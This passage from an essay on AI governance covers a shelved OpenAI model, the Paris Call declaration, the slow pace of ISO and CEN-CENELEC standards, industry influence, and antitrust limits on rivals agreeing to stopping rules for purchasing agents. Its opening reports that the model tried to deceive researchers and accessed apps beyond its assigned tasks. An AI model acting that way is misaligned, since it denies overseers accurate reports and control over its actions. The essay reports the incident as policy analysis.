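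OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been about to sell, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

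This is real evidence that a developer will give something up because of how an agent pursues its tasks. But OpenAI probably gave up little. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Customers may also dislike an agent that opens applications without permission, so holding it back may have been partly good business. Outsiders also learn more easily about models that companies shelve than about models that companies sell despite poor results in private tests.

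Joint promises have been looser. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported at the end of September that technology companies had signed a "morally binding" agreement on how they develop AI. A moral obligation may influence executives who care about their reputation, but *F* is zero in court.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is more detailed. Its text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, supported by shared technical standards. The framework should cover risks from "growing autonomy", among others. Developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support evaluation by independent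 experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each, including Japan and the United Kingdom. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration remains open to new signatories, which could account for the extra countries.

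CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. A developer can sign such a loose promise without changing much, so the signatures are weak evidence that the companies would accept a limit that hurt their business. If the signatories later agree on one, the absence of Google and Meta will matter far more, because both could sell agents without following the limit.

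### How long a standard takes

ISO (2026) gave most of the new projects on its July list 36 months to finish. A few have 24 months, and fewer have 18. A 36-month project that began that July would finish in the middle of 2029. OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in September 2026 and had planned another for October.

European AI standards have not been faster. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 about 38 months after the Commission's request, even though European committees can save time by adopting work from ISO and IEC, as the Commission's Joint Research Centre points out.

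In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the development of standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that they can publish a standard without the usual formal vote if the public enquiry on the draft has a positive result, and that small groups of experts who are already active can finish the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A first edition can therefore contain faults that somebody has already pointed out. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reports.

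The same newsletter describes a pause on new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the committee had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards, so anyone who proposed a European standard on stopping rules during that time would have had to wait.

### Who writes the standards

Committee experts are mostly volunteers whose employers pay for their time, so large companies can afford to send more of them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI committee came from companies or consultancies. This is partly unavoidable because the people who build agents know the most about them, but they also know which clauses would be expensive.

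The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, received a complaint about the committee's transparency and its mix of experts. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Consumers have some representation, since the consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that would speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies a larger part in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

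Governments also compete for influence over AI standards. China leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards, according to 南方都市报's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026), while NIST's agent initiative aims to promote American leadership in the same standards bodies. Leading a project gives a country influence over the first draft, though other national bodies still vote on the result.

An American case shows how far companies may go to win such a vote. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association responsible for the code and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal to allow plastic lost by four votes. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube* that the steel makers' campaign was not immune from competition law.

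### When rivals agree on a limit

Competition law also affects good-faith attempts to escape the prisoner's dilemma. The two vendors could agree to adopt the stopping rule, with a financial penalty for whoever breaks the agreement. But authorities are suspicious of rivals who agree to make their products less aggressive, and a purchasing agent that haggles less may leave its customers paying higher prices.

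A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once prohibited its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard is normally harmless to competition if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms, and nobody has to comply. An agreement that requires compliance can still be lawful, but it needs closer examination. However, the two vendors would ignore a voluntary standard. The vendors would be safer if customers, insurers or the law penalized non-compliance.

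If the vendors agreed on a rule such as "no further enquiries after the first acceptable offer", they would be restricting how hard every customer's agent could bargain. An agreement that only required every agent to have a limit, and let each customer set its own, would be much easier to defend.

### Standardise now or wait

The strongest reason to wait is that nobody yet knows which limits work, and there is no agreed way to test them. A committee that set a breach rate today would be guessing, and once vendors had built products and certificates around that rate, they would resist changing it.

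Delaying a rule helps only if someone does the missing work in the meantime. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's amendment made mostly cosmetic changes to the AI Act and otherwise only delayed it. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, but a delay would be equally unhelpful to someone who thought it required too little.

The 36 months are one reason to start early. A committee that waits until agents stop changing so quickly may not publish its first limits until the 2030s, after companies have connected their ordering systems to agents without limits. Agreement may also be easier now, while vendors don't yet know which of them a stopping rule would hurt most. The load line offers some support for starting with imperfect limits, because ships already carried the mark when Parliament stopped letting owners choose its position.

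A committee could soon standardise the definitions, settings and records that a stopping rule needs. These would remain useful when a vendor changed its model. It could set the maximum breach rate in a later edition, once buyers had a year or two of results from real purchases.
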